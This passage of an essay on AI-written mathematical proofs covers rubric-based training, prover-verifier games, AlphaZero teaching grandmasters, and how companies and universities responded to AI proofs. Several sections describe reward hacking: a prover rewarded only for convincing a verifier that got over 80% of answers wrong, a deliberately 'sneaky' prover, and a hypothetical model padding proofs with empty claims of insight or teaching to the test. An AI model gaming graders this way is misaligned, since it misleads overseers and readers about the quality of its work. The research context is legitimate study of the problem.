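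Several repairs make a rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes faulty rubrics before training starts, and describes another method that hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. However, a repaired rubric still covers only the faults its writer anticipated.

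### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to reward a model for writing solutions that a less capable reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer, then became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. When people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

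Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. The prover, which writes solutions, had about a thousand times the computing power of the verifier, which judges them. Each round had four steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The training program tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.
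4. The new solutions, including the tricks that worked, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The sneaky prover is meant to make the verifier harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover could learn to score well while getting more than 80% of its answers wrong. Verifiers of the size described above remained vulnerable to this until the fourth round.

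By the end of training, people who had played no part in it could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

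Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained the first, the solver, for correctness alone, and the second to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a weak verifier could check. The second model has to keep the solver's answer, and gets no reward for making a wrong answer convincing. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after rewriting. A single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee suspect that it did badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Their results show that rewriting can preserve accuracy, at least in the small, old models they used, but they didn't test whether the rewritten solutions help human readers.

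Even if the prover's training fully succeeded, its solutions would be easy to check but not necessarily easy to learn from. In one of OpenAI's examples, the trained prover works out the age of a girl's father by restating each fact and doing one multiplication at a time, which makes mistakes easy to spot. The proof that Macbeth cleaned up is also easy to check, but it has a computer try every value of y from −22 to 22 and gives little insight into the equation.

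### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A more direct approach is to test whether people learn anything. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) did this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a concept. To find out which concepts could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each one, then tested it on new positions. They also kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games explained better than human games did.

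Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, next studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
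| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first-stage puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness later justified a queen sacrifice, which players rarely make for a long-term advantage.

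On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept, out of about four. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as a single observation, results this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would still be unlikely to arise by chance, though the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

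It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the study may have prompted them to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers did make this comparison with the AI student, which learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones. The study also counted a puzzle as solved when a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is so strong. Mathematicians would need other evidence that a reader had understood a proof.

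Schut and colleagues measured the grandmasters' learning but didn't use the results to train AlphaZero. A developer could reward a model according to how much its explanations improve readers' performance. Because training requires many rewards, the developer would probably use an AI student in place of most human readers. But an AI student may cope with 50 pages of detail that would overwhelm a person, or may have already seen the material the explanation is supposed to teach.

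### One proof, three scores

A small example shows how each kind of score can go wrong. The first n odd numbers add up to n². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4².

One proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is by induction. The claim is true for n = 1, since 1 = 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². This proof is correct, but readers may wonder how anyone thought of n².

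Another proof writes the list forwards, and then backwards underneath:

1, 3, 5, 7

7, 5, 3, 1

Each column adds up to 8. In general there are n columns, each adding up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n², and the sum is n².

A proof checker gives both proofs the full reward once somebody has translated them into Lean. A model can therefore earn that reward with whichever proof is easier to find, or by citing the result if it is already in the library.

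Suppose a rubric has four requirements, with weights like those of Gunjal and colleagues: a valid proof (1.0), an account of where n² comes from (1.0), another sum that the method solves (0.7), and a numerical example (0.3). The induction meets only the first, so it scores 1.0/3.0 = 0.33. Without another sum or an example, the column proof meets the first two and scores 2.0/3.0 = 0.67. A model could add three sentences to the induction: "The key insight is that odd numbers naturally build squares. The same idea sums many other lists. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9." A lenient judge might then award the full 1.00, although these sentences teach the reader almost nothing. The risk is real because AI judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*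 (2026).

The third score depends on whether students who have read the proof can solve a related problem, such as finding the sum of the first ten numbers in the list 1, 5, 9, 13, ... The induction is little help, because it can confirm a formula but doesn't suggest one. The tenth number is 37, so with the column method each column adds up to 38, and the sum is 10 × 38 / 2 = 190.

A model could game this score by teaching to the test. If it expected such a question, it could add a recipe to the induction: "To sum a list like this, add the first and last numbers, multiply by how many there are, and halve the result." Students would get 190 without knowing why the recipe works. Asking them to sum 1, 2, 4, 8 would reveal this, because the recipe gives 18 and the true sum is 15. Students who had understood the columns could tell in advance that the recipe would fail, since the columns now add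 up to 9, 6, 6 and 9.

| What the student reads | Proof checker | Rubric with a lenient judge | Can sum 1, 5, 9, … | Can say why 1, 2, 4, 8 is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1 | 0.33 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Induction with claims of insight | 1 | 1.00 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Induction with a recipe | 1 | 0.57 | Yes | Probably not |
| Columns | 1 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |

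The student test is the best of the three, but only if the model can't predict the questions. Examiners could choose the questions after the model has written its explanation, and always include a case where the method fails. This would test two of the abilities that make up understanding a proof: adapting the argument and predicting where it would fail.

An explanation could also teach students something false. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, in which a language model translates a written proof into Lean and links the two. Readers can then try their own examples, and the system works out each step by running the checked proof. A study with 16 people found potential advantages for readers.

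### Evidence that training had worked

Suppose a developer trains a model to explain proofs, with rewards from a rubric, a weak verifier or an AI student, and saves versions along the way. New readers with similar backgrounds study the explanations without knowing which version wrote them. A week later, without AI help, they try questions that examiners chose after the explanations were finished. A comparison group reads explanations by a model trained only for correctness and asked to be clear.

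If the training reward kept rising while readers' scores levelled off or fell, the model would have drifted from teaching readers to scoring well with the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for the same divergence using a stronger AI judge instead of human readers. A constant bias in the judge, such as always scoring two points too high, can't cause this divergence because it raises every score equally.

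The developer would have good evidence of success if readers' scores rose with the reward and stayed ahead of the comparison group's, while the proofs remained as accurate as before. The gains should also appear in branches of mathematics that the training didn't cover. The developer would need to keep training well past the point where the model seemed good enough, because Goel and colleagues' grader looked reliable only for the first 120 steps.

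Such a test would take a manageable amount of reader time. If 30% of the comparison group could solve the new problems, the developer would need about 350 readers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 40%. At half an hour each, that is 175 hours per group. Using human learning as the reward would take far more time. With 40 readers each, 1,000 explanations would take 20,000 hours, and a training run may need many times more explanations. It therefore makes more sense to train on a proxy that takes little human time and test on people occasionally, which also gives the model less opportunity to learn to game the human test.

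## Can research institutions and AI companies change what they reward?

Even a model that wrote excellent explanations would do little for mathematics if companies kept releasing unexplained proofs and universities kept hiring whoever proved the most theorems. The medallists ended their declaration by asking mathematicians and AI companies to act urgently. Within weeks, both groups had detailed proposals to consider, and OpenAI's next releases showed how a company treats such advice when it doesn't have to follow it.

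### An advisory group without power

The independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, grew out of OpenAI's reaction to the declaration. Its members include Gowers, who didn't sign the declaration, and Martin Hairer, who did. Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their legal and technical support.

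Hairer knew that companies could ignore AGMAI's advice, and expected them to spin whatever it said. He joined anyway, because mathematicians who refuse to advise a company are badly placed to complain when it does badly. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, thought the companies could easily have hired academics if they had cared about academic standards. That is probably true, but hired advisers usually advise companies in private. AGMAI publishes its recommendations, so anyone can compare them with what a company does.

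On 21 September OpenAI announced that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received over 600 replies. It says a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong feelings were probably the most likely to reply.

### The advice of 29 September

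AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use. The rest is for companies that continue anyway, and what it asks of them depends on whether anyone understands the result.

A mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians normally do. A company could abuse this process by paying someone who only half understands a proof to vouch for it. Talks offer some protection because the audience can ask questions.

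If nobody understands the result yet, the company should have its models search the literature, cite related ideas and rewrite the proof in a normal mathematical style. AGMAI thinks language models make this easy. The company should then release the proof, say how the model produced it, and pay for people to work on understanding it. AGMAI wants existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money, so that the work stays "organic and community led". In *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) mentions grants and conferences as possible uses of the money.

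Companies would also help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models, according to Capucci's (2026) summary of the advice. A company that did this would lose its head start, but mathematicians could then choose the problems.

### What OpenAI did a week later

When OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, it said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026), and the table uses their counts of prompts and Lean proofs.

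| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| A literature search, with citations for related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Readable write-ups with friendly introductions | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
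| Prompts and summarised reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| The time and cost of every result | Estimated an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
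| Money for understanding, allocated by independent non-profits | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without saying who would choose them |

OpenAI did best on requests that a reader can check by counting, such as those for Lean files and attempted problems. It postponed improvements to citations and exposition, which the medallists care about more. If AGMAI is right that models can easily improve both, OpenAI had little reason to publish before making those improvements. AGMAI's list is itself a proxy for responsible behaviour, and a company can do well on the measurable items while neglecting the others.

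This will get easier as formalisation gets faster. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by 9 November it could do so in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Quanta Magazine estimates that about a third of October results came with formal proofs. OpenAI may have added more files before Leech and colleagues counted.

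People still have to check what the formal statements mean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements in the release matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

Disclosing the number of attempts was valuable because readers can't estimate a success rate from the solutions alone. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Out of 4,000 attempts, that is about one full solution in 17. Leech and colleagues contrast the release with a 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, though the earlier problems may have been easier. A company could raise its rate by adding easy problems, so AGMAI has good reason to ask how it chose them.

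Paying people to understand the results would probably cost the most. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If an expert took 100 hours to write a readable account of each of the 372 results, at $100 an hour, the total would be about $3.7 million, at least ten times the computing cost of the successful attempts. A large AI company could afford this, but it would have to find enough experts who wanted to do about 20 person-years of work. The figure of 100 hours may also be too low, because only 21% of the results are counterexamples, the kind of result that mathematicians understood quickly in the unit-distance case.

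Mathematicians will study the most exciting results even without extra funding. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, stunned leading mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. Funding would therefore make the most difference to valuable but less famous results.

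### Whether companies should test models on open problems

OpenAI defends testing its unreleased models as a way to build better tools for science, and says it is working to release the model behind the October papers so that scientists can use it.

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians never asked for this work and that OpenAI ignored "the central premise" of the advice it used to justify the release (AHM, 2026). The association called publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship.

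The association has a point, because OpenAI's announcement cites AGMAI's recommendations without mentioning that the first one was to stop. Hairer had predicted this kind of spin. But AGMAI wrote most of its advice for companies that wouldn't stop, so OpenAI could follow the rest in good faith.

OpenAI's own argument is only partly convincing. A company can test a model on unpublished problems whose answers a few mathematicians already know, without taking a discovery away from anyone. But such tests can't show whether the model can go beyond what people have done, which a company that builds research tools has reason to want to know.

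If companies stopped using models to solve math problems before release, they would mostly delay the solutions, because customers would give the same problems to the model once it went on sale. The delay would still make the process fairer, because mathematicians would all get the model at the same time and no company could publish hundreds of solutions before anyone else had tried.

### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

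On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company took a new approach by asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them.

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its proofs in mathematics and computer science while experts were still reviewing the third result. That result concerned the existence of the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force, including quantum Yang–Mills theory. Proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is half of another Millennium problem.

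AGMAI soon called for the immediate release of a withheld result. The passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October doesn't name the result, but only the Yang–Mills proof fits. AGMAI argued that everyone should have the same access. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalisation. By OpenAI's own account the formalisation was complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

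According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the decision lay with a committee of five chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, and that they hoped to release the proof the following week. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, describes the pressure on them from mathematicians and says the 1,147-page written version would have to wait.

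On 25 November the committee released everything it still held. In a statement that day, Douglas and colleagues make a good argument for checking material before releasing it. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was initially "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit earlier work. The committee still favours a short, fixed delay, which it compares with the few days preprint servers take to check submissions. But it accepts that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it.

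The comparison with preprint servers leaves out OpenAI's earlier announcement of the result. A delay protects people from a misleading claim only if the company delays the announcement too. The public heard the claim more than a week before outsiders could examine any of the proof, and a month before they could see all the material. The committee eventually marked the remaining material as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of. It could have done much the same in October, when other experts might have helped find the weakness.

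AGMAI meant its advice for any AI company, and the next famous result came from Anthropic. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and posted the Lean files on a personal website without a readable paper. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that the Lean community certified the proof within a day and that nobody has read all 17 million lines of its code. He quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

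By AGMAI's list, the formalisation is complete, but the exposition is missing and the files are in the wrong place. Still, a readable account could take months or years, and AGMAI also wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible. The mathematician Alpöge has publicly promised to work on understanding and explaining the argument.

### The Leiden recommendations

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks more of mathematicians and public bodies than of companies. It doesn't estimate the costs of its recommendations or discuss loopholes, but both are easy to sketch for four of the main recommendations.

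| Recommendation | Who must act | Main cost | An obvious loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI in papers | Authors | Minutes per paper | Say nothing, since readers often can't tell |
| Require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs | Mathematical societies and journals | Authors' and referees' time | Have a model write the description |
| Insist on peer-reviewed publication | Mathematical societies | Referees' time | Get the publicity from a press release first |
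| Support research laboratories independent of industry | Societies and research funders | Salaries and computing | Accept company money under another name |

Disclosure has made the most progress. According to the declaration, many journals, publishers and professional organisations already have guidelines for it. The International Mathematical Union's endorsement of the declaration doesn't bind journals, universities or companies. Independent funding would be harder to arrange, though Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* says it could help mathematicians keep a say in how their field develops.

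The working group concedes that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their role in public policy. It asks that companies' collaborations with mathematicians meet the profession's standards, and that employees remain free to speak openly about company policy.

In *The Leiden Declaration* (profbachman), a critic objects that these recommendations preserve the culture of mathematics more than its values, and would prefer new forms of recognition and new standards for publication and tenure. The objection is fair for much of the list. Disclosure and peer review make published work more trustworthy, but a department could enforce both and still hire whoever had proved the most theorems.

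### Credit for showing how an idea could arise

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, suggests giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that mathematicians have given to proofs of open problems (*If math is more than proof*, 2026, a guest post on Tao's blog). A motivated explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?"

A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has met the problem it solves, and it may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. It should also show why the theorem is worth stating. A proof, by contrast, puts definitions first, and every statement in it must be correct.

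Suppose we want to measure how spread out some numbers are. A textbook might simply define the variance as the average squared distance from the mean. A motivated explanation could start with a more obvious idea, averaging the differences from the mean. For 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5 and the differences are −3, −1 and 4. Differences from the mean always average zero, so this measure is useless. Squaring the differences stops the negative ones from cancelling the positive ones.

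A good reason to square distances from the mean, rather than just drop their minus signs, is that variances of independent quantities add up and average distances don't. If you win or lose $1 on a coin toss, the average distance from the mean is 1, and so is the variance. With two tosses, the four equally likely totals are −2, 0, 0 and 2, so the variance doubles to 2 while the average distance is still 1.

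Sanderson admits that no program will be able to check such explanations: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." But he chose the word "motivated" over "lucid" because readers can ask of each new idea whether it is clear where it came from. He thinks the answer is close enough to yes or no for practical purposes. An explanation of variance that stopped after the first mention of squaring would fail this test for some readers.

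Journals, prize committees and universities would have to provide the credit, and experts would have to spend time reading the explanations. Writing them can also take a long time. Gowers estimated that editing the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Sanderson considers one of the best collections of such work, took about half his working time for five years. Gowers thought he probably wouldn't have had the chance without a Fields Medal.

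A motivated explanation is easier to fake than a proof, because an author can invent a plausible motive afterwards. Sanderson likes a genre called "discovery fiction", which doesn't have to describe how anyone really found the idea, so a committee can't check it against the history. AI models could also produce such accounts in large numbers, and a committee that counted them would repeat the mistake it made by counting papers. The committee would do better to read one or two and question the author about them.

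Sanderson acknowledges that he explains mathematics for a living, though he works outside academia and wouldn't benefit from academic credit. No one has adopted his proposal as policy yet. Tao wants a similar change. In his lecture at the 2026 congress, which McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

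### Changing who gets hired

The most detailed plan for universities comes from a summit of 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry, held at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) agrees with much of Doğan and Zibrowius's complaint. It says that departments have relied mainly on theorem production for decades, and that mathematicians must stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially a proof that AI tools can supply with little work.

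The report recommends that departments give credit for simplifying arguments, posing new questions, formalising proofs, and turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. This would complement the funding that AGMAI calls for from companies. A grant could pay a young mathematician to spend a year explaining an AI proof, but the work would be a poor career move if the next hiring committee ignored it.

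Some of the advice addresses students' worries. Departments should value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI has produced overlapping work. They might also accept research statements that omit future plans, which would help applicants who fear that somebody will give their best problems to a model.

According to the report, its proposed changes may temporarily put a greater burden on staff. If a department had two people each spend an hour on an explanation by each of 40 shortlisted candidates, it would need 80 hours of staff time, while counting papers takes almost none. The wider range of criteria also increases the risk of favouritism, which Bessis credited the old honor code with limiting. A committee that can reward leadership, exposition or good questions will find it easier to justify choosing a friend.

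Candidates could also game the new application documents that the report suggests, such as communication statements and explanatory videos. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing stopped being a good sign of quality once language models could produce it, and communication statements would probably become unreliable for the same reason. Live questions are harder to prepare for. The report says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when Lean or an AI model has checked them, and a department could apply that standard by asking candidates to defend their work without a model.

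Departments haven't had time to show whether they will follow the advice, and candidates who act on it before departments do are taking a risk. A student who spends a year writing explanations will later apply for jobs at many universities. If only one in ten values that work, proving theorems is still the safer choice. Departments would therefore have more influence if many announced the same change together, well before the students it affects start applying.

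The report recommends that a paper using a result cite whichever references will help the reader most, and individual mathematicians can do this without waiting for their departments. If they did, whoever best explained a theorem would earn citations that now go to whoever proved it first. Friends could still cite one another's mediocre explanations, as they already do with papers, but committees that still counted citations would at least give credit for some of the work that helps people understand.
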